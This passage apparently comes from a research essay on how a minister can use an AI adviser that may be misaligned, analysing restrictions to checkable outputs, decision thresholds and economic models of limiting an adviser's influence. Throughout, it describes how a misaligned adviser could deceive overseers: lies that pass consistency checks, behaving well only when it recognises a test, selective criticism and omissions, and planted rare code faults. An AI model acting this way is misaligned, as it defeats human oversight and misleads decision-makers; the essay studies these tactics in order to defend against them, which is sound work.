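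Critics object that Carlsmith's categories hide how much normal science depends on conceptual judgement. One of their examples is how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Some sources give about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating both measurements would only confirm both numbers. The shorter figure is probably the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, so somebody had to notice that the experiment wasn't measuring what the researchers thought it was.

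Carlsmith replies that once someone suggests this explanation, scientists can probably test it, so the example still belongs to normal science. He seems right about the example, but the critics have a better point about omissions. An AI's claim that a paper has missed nothing is as hard to confirm as a report of "no errors found", so an AI trained to produce checkable insights could still routinely overlook important ones. Some of the forfeited value therefore goes unnoticed.

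Other critics would drop the categories and talk only about what is easy or hard to verify. But the categories still help the minister decide what to do. She can pay for an experiment on the steel, but no experiment will settle how to weigh a neighbour's safety against cheaper electricity.

Training makes the problem worse even if the adviser has no hidden goal. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training on human approval concentrates an AI's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also points out that science has often recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory forced them to abandon it. The minister will decide about this plant only once, so a bad decision can't be corrected that way.

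For conceptual questions, some of the value the restriction appears to forfeit may never have been available. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, developers can't easily train an AI to give good answers, and the honest adviser in the comparison may not be much wiser than the minister. But Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy and useful for thinking through such questions, so this is a reason to lower the estimate of the loss, but not to zero.

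### Testing strategic judgement

Some people who build forecasting and decision tools think that strategic judgement is easier to check than it looks. They point out that AI has become good at parts of programming that no simple test measures, such as making code elegant and easy to maintain. They also note that most of the human strategists people listen to now have never had their judgement tested, so a partly tested AI might still be an improvement.

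Suggested tests include how well an AI plays strategy games such as Civilization V, how well it forecasts, and whether its arguments are consistent. The most interesting test is to have it predict what particular experts would conclude after careful deliberation. This turns an open-ended recommendation into a forecast that can be checked against the experts' conclusions. A ministry would ask "What would these five engineers and economists recommend after a month with all the evidence?" instead of "What should we do?"

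The ministry could ask this about 200 decisions a year, then pick ten at random and convene the experts for those. The experts would have to deliberate without seeing the adviser's answers or arguments. If the adviser slanted its answers on 20 of the 200 decisions, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one of those 20 was picked. The experts' disagreement would then count against the adviser, though it would take more than one such case to show that it was biased.

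If the adviser slanted only its answer about the plant, the chance of that answer being drawn would be just 5%. For a decision that large, the minister should convene the experts anyway. The method is therefore most useful for medium-sized decisions, where it could recover some of the advice that the restriction withholds. It can't recover whatever the AI understands better than the experts do, which might be most of a very capable adviser's value. The other tests have a more familiar weakness, which is that a strategic adviser can play Civilization very well and still lie about the plant.

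The same optimists say that good strategic advice often changes very little, which is a reason to think the loss is smaller than it seems. Conventional wisdom is frequently decent, and when leaders choose badly, someone has often already told them the right answer. They guess that a company that improved its overall strategy by 20% might increase its profits by only 0.5%. If the minister will close the plant because her party promised to, an honest recommendation to keep it open is worth almost nothing.

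### When rivals take unrestricted advice

A small loss can become serious when a cautious user competes with people who accept any advice that seems to work. Suppose two electricity companies start at the same size, and each would grow by 5% a year without AI. The first follows every recommendation from its AI and grows by 7% a year. The second restricts its AI to checkable outputs, keeps three-quarters of the benefit, and grows by 6.5%. After ten years, the first company is about 5% larger than the second. If the restriction removed the whole benefit, the first would be about 21% larger.

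Now suppose that the rival's adviser is misaligned and its advice wipes out half of the rival's value in the tenth year. The cautious company benefits from its caution only if it is still in business by then, and investors may have moved their money to the faster-growing rival long before. Christiano lists this among the hard problems of alignment. If people can't recognise subtly bad behaviour until years later, competition will push them towards it.

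Speed can matter as much as quality. When the minister negotiates the price of imported power with the neighbouring country, her counterpart may have an AI that replies to every offer within minutes, while her officials need a day to check each calculation. She can avoid much of this delay if her officials work out beforehand which prices and quantities she should accept, because she can then respond to most offers immediately.

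Competitors would lose less if they all followed the same restriction. Two traders who both wait a day to check their models are no worse off relative to each other. But an agreement to do this would be hard to enforce, because a director can privately ask a chatbot what to do and then present the answer as her own. A ministry is in a better position than a company, because no competitor can drive it out of business and it can require its officials to keep records of how they used AI.

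In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky argues that even if all the powerful developers kept an agreement to hold back on the most dangerous AI systems, they would only delay disaster, because computing power and knowledge would keep spreading to weaker developers. He says avoiding it altogether would require both hardware and software progress to stop everywhere.

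## How far to restrict when alignment is unknown

Restricting an adviser makes it less useful if it is aligned and prevents harm if it isn't, so the right choice depends partly on how likely misalignment is. A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates this. The numbers measure how much better or worse off the minister is than if she had decided without an adviser.

Unrestricted advice is worth 100 if the adviser is aligned and −400 if it is misaligned. Restricted advice is worth only 60 if the adviser is aligned, because she gives up its recommendations. If it is misaligned, she still gets a benefit of 30 from outputs her officials have checked, but misleading outputs that slip past them do 20 of harm. Checking costs 5 either way. If p is the probability of misalignment, the expected values are

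unrestricted: 100(1 − p) − 400p = 100 − 500p

restricted: 60(1 − p) + (30 − 20)p − 5 = 55 − 50p.

The two are equal at p = 10%, and the restriction is better above that. The last column of the table gives the results if twice as much harm gets through.

| Chance of misalignment | Unrestricted advice | Restricted, 20 of harm slips through | Restricted, 40 of harm slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 55 | 55 |
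| 5% | 75 | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 20% | 0 | 45 | 41 |
| 50% | −150 | 30 | 20 |
| 100% | −400 | 5 | −15 |

Doubling that harm barely changes when the restriction beats unrestricted advice, since the threshold rises only to about 10.5%. But it lowers the value of a restricted adviser that is certain to be misaligned from 5 to −15. The minister would then do better with no adviser, even though the restriction removes 96% of the loss from unrestricted advice.

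"Better than unrestricted advice" and "net-positive if alignment fails" are different tests. The restriction easily passes the first because unrestricted advice is so bad in that case. It passes the second only if the checked benefit exceeds the cost of checking plus the harm from misleading outputs that officials miss. Here, that harm must stay below 25. It is also the hardest number to estimate, because officials can count the misleading outputs they caught but not the ones they missed.

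The comparison also assumes that having an adviser doesn't change what the minister learns from other sources. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who get AI advice and then decide how much more information to pay for. The advice may make their decisions better or worse because it can change how much they look for. If the minister's officials skipped research worth 10 because the adviser had already given them some checked quotations, the value at p = 100% would fall from 5 to −5.

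### Limiting what the AI can influence

The restriction relies on people checking what the adviser says. They could instead limit how much its advice can change, which bounds the harm even if nobody can check the advice. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an economic model of this approach.

In the model, a designer, such as a hospital, decides which patients should get a risky treatment. It gains 1 for each treated patient who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. It knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones.

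The hospital can give an AI an extra attribute of the patients that might predict who needs treatment, such as a pattern in their heartbeats. The AI reports how common the need is among patients with and without the attribute. The hospital then treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment, according to the report.

The hospital can't tell whether the AI is aligned or misaligned. Both types know the truth, but an aligned AI reports it, while a misaligned AI reports whatever will hurt the hospital most. The hospital's only safeguard is a consistency check, which rejects any report that conflicts with the known size of each group or the known share of all patients who need treatment.

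In Fudenberg and Liang's main example, 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats them all and gets an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. If it ignored the AI, it would treat nobody and get 0, since treating everybody would give 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

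A misaligned AI can use the same attribute to do a lot of damage.

| Group | Patients who really need treatment | What the AI reports | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of patients | All of them | None of them | Treats nobody |
| 60% of patients | None of them | Two-thirds of them | Treats everybody |

The lie passes the consistency check because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the share the hospital expects. The hospital treats 60% of its patients, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6. The check confirmed only the total, so it missed the AI's lie about which patients made it up. A ministry that checks an adviser's summary figures against published totals is exposed to the same kind of lie.

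### Trust, distrust and the hedge

The hospital can protect itself by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If the attribute singles out slightly less than 20% of them, the remaining group is more than 80% of patients. To get that group treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of it needs treatment. That would be over 40% of all patients, so the consistency check would reject the report. The AI can therefore get only the small group treated, and at worst the hospital treats nearly 20% of patients unnecessarily.

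Fudenberg and Liang call this choice the hedge point. At the trust point, the hospital gives the AI the attribute that would let an aligned AI identify every patient who needs treatment. At the distrust point, it gives the AI nothing it can use. Which point is best depends on how much weight the hospital puts on the worst case. The last column follows from their payoffs.

| Choice | Patients singled out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when the weight on the worst case is |
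|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The hedge works only if the limit is tight enough. If the attribute singled out 21% of patients, the AI could claim that just over half of the other 79% needed treatment, and the claim would pass the check. The best case would hardly improve, but the worst case would jump from about −0.2 to −0.41. (Fudenberg and Liang's discussion of the example implies −0.79, but that can't be right, because only 60% of the patients don't need treatment. Their general formula gives −0.41.)

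When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI has less room to lie and the hedge point disappears. If 30% need it and the hospital will accept treating at most 10% by mistake, the hospital can enforce that limit without checking any diagnoses by choosing an attribute that singles out 10% of patients. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least 45% of all patients need treatment, when only 30% do.

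A ministry could use the same idea for decisions that come in large numbers. Suppose the country has 1,000 ageing transformers, and the AI may choose 50 of them for early replacement at €200,000 each. If it deliberately picks 50 sound ones, the ministry wastes at most €10 million. The engineers don't have to understand how the AI chose.

### Controlling numbers and inputs

Fudenberg and Liang (2026) revised the model so that the hospital fixes in advance how many patients it will treat, and the AI chooses only which ones. If the hospital commits to treating 40%, the misaligned AI can no longer get 60% treated, and the worst case in the original example improves from −0.6 to −0.4.

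Limiting how many cases an AI may select doesn't improve the trade-off between risk and reward. If the AI has unrestricted information, each extra unit of benefit in the best case still adds one unit of harm in the worst case. If a hospital halves the number of patients the AI may select, it halves both the best-case benefit and the worst-case harm.

The hospital can get a better trade-off by controlling what the AI's information can reveal. In the revised paper's example, four in nine patients would benefit from treatment, and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted information, treating four in nine patients gives 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst. The weighted average is −1/9, so the hospital would do better to ignore the AI.

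Now suppose the hospital gives the AI information that can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The hospital treats one patient in six. In the best case, all of them benefit and the hospital gains 1/6. In the worst case, a third benefit and it loses 1/18. The weighted average is now +1/36, so the AI is worth using even though the hospital gives the worst case more weight than the best.

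This works because the AI needs different information to help than to harm. A misaligned AI can't pick out the patients whom treatment would hurt most if it has no information that distinguishes them. For patients who will probably benefit, the rule is reversed, and the AI should have information that can identify who would be harmed. It is hard to know what a piece of information could reveal before anyone has studied how it relates to the outcome. A language model may also be able to infer information the hospital withheld.

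### What the model leaves out

The worst case in both versions assumes unfavorable facts about the world as well as a dishonest AI. A loss of 0.6 requires the AI to lie and the attribute to predict perfectly who needs treatment, so that the lie can send the treatment to exactly the wrong people. If the attribute were unrelated to need, 40% of each group would need treatment. The same lie would still get the larger group treated, but the loss would be only 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12.

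The best case is equally optimistic, since even an honest AI can't help if the attribute is useless. The weight on the worst case is therefore not quite the probability of misalignment. A minister who used that probability would be assuming that the facts turn out as badly as possible whenever the AI is misaligned and as well as possible whenever it is aligned.

The AI in the model is also either perfectly aligned or set on doing as much harm as possible. An adviser that aims to please is neither, and would probably do less damage than one set on harm. The AI in the model knows the whole truth, so it never makes honest mistakes, and the hospital decides only once, so it can't learn from the results. Fudenberg and Liang list partial alignment, repeated decisions and separating bad luck from bad intentions as subjects for later work.

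The most important limitation for the minister is that she has only one plant, so she can't let the adviser influence 10% of the decision to close it.

### Limiting how far one claim can move a decision

For a single decision, the decision-maker can limit how far the adviser can change her mind. Dworczak and Smolin model an adviser that is honest with a known probability. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a "trust region". The decision-maker accepts the probability the adviser reports if it falls inside the region, and otherwise replaces it with a value on the region's edge.

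In their medical example, a doctor and an AI each have separate evidence about whether a patient is ill, and the doctor decides whether to order more tests. If missing an illness is as bad as testing a healthy patient, their formula gives these regions:

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor should accept as they are |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
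| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the doctor's own evidence suggests a 30% chance of illness, and the AI reports 95%. If she took the report at face value, she would combine the two into an 89% chance and order the tests. If she thinks the AI is 75% likely to be aligned, she should treat its 95% as 64%. The combined chance is then 43%, so she shouldn't order them. A decision-maker has to discount extreme claims most because they do the most damage when they are false.

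This suggests a middle course when the minister asks about risk. If the adviser reports that an accident is almost impossible, she could treat the report as moderately good news and ask for separate evidence before relying on it. The exact limits in the table wouldn't apply, because accident risks are far below 50% to begin with.

Clipping doesn't help when the minister has only two options and no information of her own. Dworczak and Smolin show that she should then either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. Suppose she would keep the plant open by default. Weighted by probability, the situations where closing it is better add up to a gain of 30, and those where closing it is worse add up to a loss of 70. She should follow the adviser only if it is more than 70/(30 + 70) = 70% likely to be aligned. The required probability is never below 50% for a choice like this.

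When there are many possible answers, advice can be useful even if the adviser is probably dishonest. If one of ten pipes is leaking, a random pipe has a 10% chance of being the right one. A pipe named by an adviser that is only 15% likely to be honest is still a better place to start.

### A flat ban or graded rules

A flat ban on recommendations is easy for officials to understand, and it leaves a persuasive adviser no room to argue that a particular decision deserves an exception. But it restricts advice on minor decisions, such as the wording of a leaflet, as tightly as advice on major ones, such as the future of a nuclear plant.

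In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue formally that whether to let an AI decide for you should depend on the kind of decision. Delegating a decision takes more trust than asking for advice. Someone delegating every possible decision would need to be confident that the AI's values match their own almost perfectly. For a particular kind of decision, they may do better by delegating even to a fairly misaligned AI, if it knows enough more than they do. People already delegate in this way to financial advisers, even though the advisers want fees that their clients would rather not pay.

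The minister could grade decisions by stakes, reversibility and evidence of alignment. The earlier calculation gives a general rule for stakes. If the restriction loses F when the adviser is aligned and saves S when it is misaligned, it is worth imposing when p is above F/(F + S). In the first example, F was 45 and S was 405, which gives a threshold of 10%. The figures below are also made up, except for the €11.2 million, which comes from the earlier estimate of forfeited value. For the plant, they assume a misleading recommendation would raise the chance of a €50 billion accident by one percentage point.

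| Decision | Lost if the adviser is aligned | Saved if it is misaligned | Restrict above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an energy-saving leaflet | €5,000 | €5,000 | 50% |
| Which towns first try a scheme to cut evening demand | €100,000 | €400,000 | 20% |
| Whether to keep the plant open | €11.2 million | €500 million | 2.2% |

An early review can limit the harm from mistakes that are reversible. In the earlier example, unrestricted advice from a misaligned adviser causes 400 units of harm. If this harm builds up evenly over ten years, and the ministry could notice and reverse the mistake after one year, the harm would fall to 40, and the harm that occurs despite the restriction would fall from 20 to 2. The restriction would then be worthwhile only if the probability of misalignment were above about 42%, instead of 10%. However, the ministry can only reverse a mistake it notices, and a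 strategic adviser would prefer mistakes that take longer than a year to show.

Evidence of alignment should count only to the extent that a misaligned adviser would have struggled to produce it. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 20% chance that her adviser is misaligned, and the adviser then passes a test that every aligned adviser would pass. The chance falls to 11% if half of misaligned advisers would fail the test, but only to 19% if one in twenty would fail because the others recognise the test and behave well.

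Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, propose making tests harder to recognise. The AI doesn't know whether a task is real or a test, and it can't remember the tasks it has already done. In their model, with enough tests, a misaligned AI either fails one eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. A ministry could do this with routine questions it asks hundreds of times a year. It would be much harder with the plant, because an adviser that has read the news could recognise an invented plant.

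Graded rules also create a new risk that an official in a hurry will grade a decision as minor so that she can use the adviser's recommendation. Small decisions can add up, too. A thousand bad recommendations that cost €5,000 each cost €5 million, and if one misaligned model makes them all, they may all err in the same direction. The ministry should therefore write down the grades before it consults the adviser and cap the total value of decisions that rest on unchecked advice.

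Under such rules, an official could take the adviser's suggestions for the leaflet, test the scheme in two or three of the towns the adviser chose before expanding it, and use only checkable outputs for the plant. The rules are as firm as a ban for the decisions where an exception would be most dangerous. A ministry that can't stop its staff from misclassifying decisions may still be better off with the flat ban.

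### When nobody knows the probability

All of these thresholds seem to require knowing the probability of misalignment, which nobody does. One official might put it at 5% and another at 60%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

But the officials only need to agree on which side of the threshold the number falls. In the table above, both would restrict advice about the plant, since 5% and 60% are both above 2.2%. They would disagree about the leaflet, where a mistake would do little harm. Their disagreement matters most for decisions in between, such as the choice of towns, where the ministry can limit the number of towns instead of settling the argument.

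The minister can still use the probability of misalignment if she is unsure what it is. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, she can use the average, 20%. The expected values in the first example change at a constant rate as p rises, so using 20% gives the same answer as calculating them at 1% and 39% and averaging the results.

One weakness of the reply by thresholds is that the thresholds depend on estimates of harm, which may be as uncertain as the AI's alignment. If the harm from a misaligned adviser's unrestricted advice were 100 instead of 400, the first example's threshold would be 30%. If it were 4,000, the threshold would be 1.1%. Still, officials have more evidence about the harm, since they know what the plant is worth and can study past accidents, than about an AI's goals, for which they have very little.

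The test of being net-positive if alignment fails avoids the problem because it doesn't use the probability of alignment. In the first version of the example, restricted advice is worth 55 if the adviser is aligned and 5 if it is misaligned. Restricted advice is therefore worth more than having no adviser, whatever the probability of alignment, so both officials can support using it.

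## Which uses still help if the adviser is misaligned

An adviser can be worth having overall even if some of its uses do harm. The ministry should therefore judge each use separately, asking whether the minister would be better off consulting the adviser than not, even if it were misaligned.

### Four conditions for a safe use

A use will probably pass this test if it meets four conditions:

- Checking the output costs less than the output is worth.
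- An error that gets past the check does limited harm.
- The person sets the question, not the adviser.
- The person doesn't treat the adviser's silence, or anything it leaves out, as evidence.

Limiting the harm an error can do matters because no check catches every error. Suppose one output in 200 contains an error that officials miss. If the error costs €1,000, the average loss is €5 per output, and most useful outputs are worth more than that. If it causes a €50 billion accident, the average loss is €250 million per output, more than any output could save in officials' time.

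The adviser shouldn't set the question, since it could pick one whose true answer favours its own goal. Officials shouldn't treat its silence as evidence, since a misaligned adviser keeps quiet whenever that suits it.

Whether a use meets these conditions depends on what people do with the output. A program that fails once a year is tolerable in a holiday calendar but dangerous in a reactor's control room. A misaligned adviser can also do much more damage when its output replaces the officials' own work than when it adds to it.

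The table applies the conditions to ten uses. The verdicts are rough judgements that assume the adviser knows about the checks and tries to evade them.

| Use | Cheap to check? | Limited harm from a missed error? | Person sets the question? | Safe to ignore omissions? | Still helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage in a closed archive | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, if officials also search | Yes |
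| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if an engineer writes the statement | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tested code | Partly | Only in minor programs | Yes | No, because untested inputs matter | For minor tasks |
| Pointing out flaws in a human draft | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggesting options | Usually | Usually | Partly | Yes, if others also suggest some | Usually |
| Short-run forecasts used beside others | Only afterwards | Yes, if the adviser has little weight | Yes | Yes | Usually |
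| Summarising a literature | No | No | Partly | No | Only as a reading list |
| Ranking what deserves attention | No | No | No | No | Only as extra suggestions |
| Long-run forecasts | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strategic advice | No | No | Partly | No | No |

### Uses that add to a person's own work

Suppose the plant's archive contains 20 relevant passages, ten that favour the extension and ten that count against it. An official's own keyword search finds six of each. A misaligned adviser finds all 20 but shows her only the ten favourable ones. If she has stopped doing her own searches, she sees no passages against the extension. If she still runs her own search, she has ten for and six against, including four that her search missed. Because she knows the adviser supplied those four, she can avoid treating the ten-to-six split as a fair picture of the archive.

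A machine-checked proof is useful from any adviser, as long as an engineer wrote the statement being proved. But the adviser could deliberately fail to find a proof. For example, if it wants a ministry to buy another company's pumps, it could report that it couldn't prove the current ones always start in time, so the engineer shouldn't treat that failure as evidence about the pumps.

Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs that someone tries. If a program fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss the fault 99% of the time, and an adviser that plants a fault can make it much rarer. The ministry is better off with programs whose results officials can check every time. For example, the adviser's program might write the timetable for maintenance crews, and a much simpler program written by an official could confirm that every job has a crew and no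 crew is in two places at once. A fault would then cause only a delay. No such check protects the software that starts the backup pumps, because its first bad result could be an accident.

A suggested option does little harm by itself, since officials can examine and reject it, but their time is limited. A misaligned adviser could steer them away from the cheaper five-year repair by suggesting a dozen plausible alternatives, each of which takes a day to rule out. The ministry can prevent this by collecting options from its own staff first and then letting the adviser add, say, three.

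Short-run forecasts are harder to classify, because nobody can check them before the minister acts. They can still help if the adviser is one forecaster among several. Suppose four people put the chance of a power cut next winter at 15%, 20%, 25% and 35%, and the ministry takes the median of all five forecasts, including the adviser's. If the adviser forecasts 80%, the median is 25%, and if it forecasts 0%, the median is 20%. The adviser can't move the median outside that range. If the ministry took the average instead, the same two forecasts would give 35% and 19%. The protection disappears if three of the five forecasts come from copies of one model, or if the people see the adviser's forecast before they make their own.

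Some evidence suggests that people can benefit from a flawed forecaster. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave people one of two AI assistants to help with forecasting questions. One offered high-quality advice, and the researchers designed the other to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both made people 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. This is only weak evidence about a strategic adviser, though, because the flawed assistant wasn't pushing anyone towards a chosen answer.

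### Why a reported flaw is worth more than a clean report

Even if the adviser is misaligned, officials can check a flaw it points out in their draft, but a report of no flaws gives them nothing to check. The same is true when one AI checks another AI's advice.

A specific criticism can help officials even if it comes from a misaligned critic, because they can check it themselves. If the critic says that page 12 of their draft leaves out a cost, they can open page 12 and look. How much a report of no flaws should reassure them depends on whether the critic is honest. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the draft contains a serious flaw. If an honest critic that finds 80% of such flaws reports none, the chance falls to about 17%. A misaligned critic that wants the flaw to stay will report none whether or not there is one, so the chance remains 50%. If the officials think their critic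 is equally likely to be either kind, a report of no flaws lowers the chance only to 37.5%.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) shows how useful reported flaws can be. Models that OpenAI trained to criticise code caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review it. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", so a clean report can mean little. They sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but teams of people and critics reported fewer of these while catching about as many real bugs as the critics alone. The critics were 2024 models, and nobody had trained them to hide anything.

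A critic that reports only real flaws can still mislead by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose the draft has ten arguments for the extension and ten for closure, and four on each side contain a small mistake. A critic that favours the extension could report only the four mistakes on the closure side. If officials deleted those arguments, the draft would have ten arguments for the extension and six for closure. They should instead repair the arguments where they can, and ask someone else to look for mistakes in the case for the extension. Criticism is still one of the safest uses, because officials can go back to their original draft.

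### Uses that replace a person's judgement

To check a summary of the research on ageing welds, an official would have to read the research, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Many people may not do this. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a trial of an AI system for literature reviews, found that 22 of 63 participants would accept the system's summaries and reports without further checks after using it only briefly, even though trust got the lowest average rating of anything measured. None of them completed a full review, so some might become more careful with real work. The ministry can still use a summary as a reading list, alongside the studies its own search finds.

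Ranking is even harder to check, because an adviser that decides what the minister reads first doesn't need to make any statements. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 4,965 American users of the social network X. For about seven weeks, participants used either a chronological feed or one selected and ordered by X's algorithm. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Their party allegiance didn't measurably change.

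Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, and the researchers think this is partly because people keep following the accounts it showed them. The minister might likewise keep the priorities she picked up from a biased adviser after she stopped using it. She would risk less by reading what her own staff put first and then looking at a few extra suggestions from the adviser. The experiment tested more than the order of posts, though, because the algorithm also added posts from accounts people didn't follow.

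Nobody can score a ten-year forecast of the plant's safety in time, and a wrong one could contribute to an accident. Strategic advice usually combines such a forecast with a ranking of what matters and a choice among options, so it has the weaknesses of all three. The minister might still benefit from it if she ignored the conclusion and used only the new options and any flaws identified in her plan, since her officials can examine those separately. But she would have to read the recommendation to find them, and it might persuade her, so it would be safer to ask only for options and flaws.

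### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

Forethought describes two risks that could make these problems worse as AI systems take over more of the work of building epistemic tools. One is epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen when developers have no good way to tell what is true, and so optimise a tool for something that only resembles truth, such as answers that people find satisfying. It can happen even if the tool doesn't seek power. In Forethought's most extreme example, people might hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

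Trust lock-in happens when people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and the tool keeps them relying on it by recommending itself. Someone with an agenda could build such a tool deliberately, but Forethought thinks it is perhaps more likely that a mediocre early tool would win people's trust before better ones existed. In another article, Forethought argues that the problem can reinforce itself, because people with worse tools and information find it harder to recognise better ones.

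Forethought's examples imply a rough ranking by how hard it is to establish the truth. Forecasting is the easiest, since most forecasts eventually resolve and a good forecaster can build a public record. Tracking misinformation takes more editorial judgement, and there Forethought worries mainly about trust lock-in, because a tool that people trust to settle what is true has enormous influence. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people are poor at judging on the spot whether an idea clarifies a question or just feels satisfying, so Forethought finds epistemic misalignment most concerning here.

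This ranking fits the table fairly well, but a misaligned adviser could make misinformation tracking more dangerous than its middle position suggests. Suppose the environmental group and the plant's operator have each made ten false claims, and the adviser corrects nine of the group's and two of the operator's. Choosing which claims to correct is a form of ranking, so officials could confirm that all eleven corrections are right and still conclude that the group lies far more often.

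Forethought wants outsiders to be able to audit epistemic tools. It also favours getting good tools into use early, partly because some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway. Early use makes sense for a developer with good intentions, but the minister can't verify anyone's intentions. If the ministry keeps its own archive, list of questions and forecasting records, though, it can replace the adviser without starting again.

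### When checkable uses do harm anyway

A use can meet all four conditions and still leave the minister worse off by changing her other habits. For example, she may start to trust the adviser's unchecked outputs because its checked ones were good.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with different accuracy on each task. When people rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. They then adjusted to the new task only about half as fast as the evidence justified. If hundreds of accurate quotations raised the minister's estimate of the adviser's accuracy by 30 points, the same pattern would raise her estimate of its accuracy on strategy by 9 to 12 points,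 and she would get little feedback on strategy to correct her.

If an adviser is honest, its accuracy on checked outputs is some reason to trust it on other tasks, because a system that does one task well may do others well too. But a strategic adviser has a strong incentive to be accurate on checked outputs to earn that trust. The restriction gives it fewer chances to exploit the trust, since the ministry's adviser gives no recommendations, though the minister could still ask the same model for one at home.

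Using AI only for checkable work may draw officials' attention towards questions whose answers are easy to check. Officials assessing a plant could spend a month refining its cost model and an afternoon on how much risk its neighbours should have to accept. Some critics think AI development already has this bias, because it speeds up fields with quick feedback, such as maths and coding, much more than philosophy or long-term strategy.

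The evidence here is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million research papers and found that AI use shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63%, as work moved towards the areas with the most data. Individual scientists have little reason to resist this, because those who use AI publish about three times as many papers, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, a page about the same study.

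AI can also widen scientists' attention. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins with no earlier structural information rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. It found no such shift in early drug development. Both studies concern the data available to scientists, not how easily they can check an AI's output, so they don't settle whether a ministry's attention would narrow or widen. The ministry could protect itself by deciding how much time each question deserves before it sees any output.

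Loss of skill would undermine the restriction more directly, because an output is verifiable only if someone still knows how to verify it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In two of them, some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked through fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In the first trial, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated that gap. They fixed this in the second trial, and the gap was smaller, with 71% solved against 77%.

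| Group in the second trial | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 77% |
| Used it mainly to get answers | 65% |
| Used it mainly for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had it but reported not using it | 89% |

The groups scored about equally well on an initial test, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so how they used it may not explain all the differences in the table. Still, the pattern is mildly encouraging for the restriction, because pointing out a flaw in an official's draft is closer to giving a hint than to giving an answer.

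Skill loss may also be temporary. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Discussing the items with an AI improved their accuracy by 21%. On new items straight after these discussions, their unaided accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study. But their accuracy before using the AI in each session didn't change significantly. They may have been relying on the AI temporarily rather than losing the underlying skill.

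Some lost skills hardly matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The ministry's engineers, however, need to keep their skills because they have to notice when the adviser is wrong. The ministry could have them build one cost model in ten without AI, for practice and to check that they still can.

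Sharma and colleagues were mainly interested in people who hand their judgement over to an AI. They used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what they should say to a romantic partner and seem to have sent the AI's messages word for word. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average and seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know what caused the increase, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

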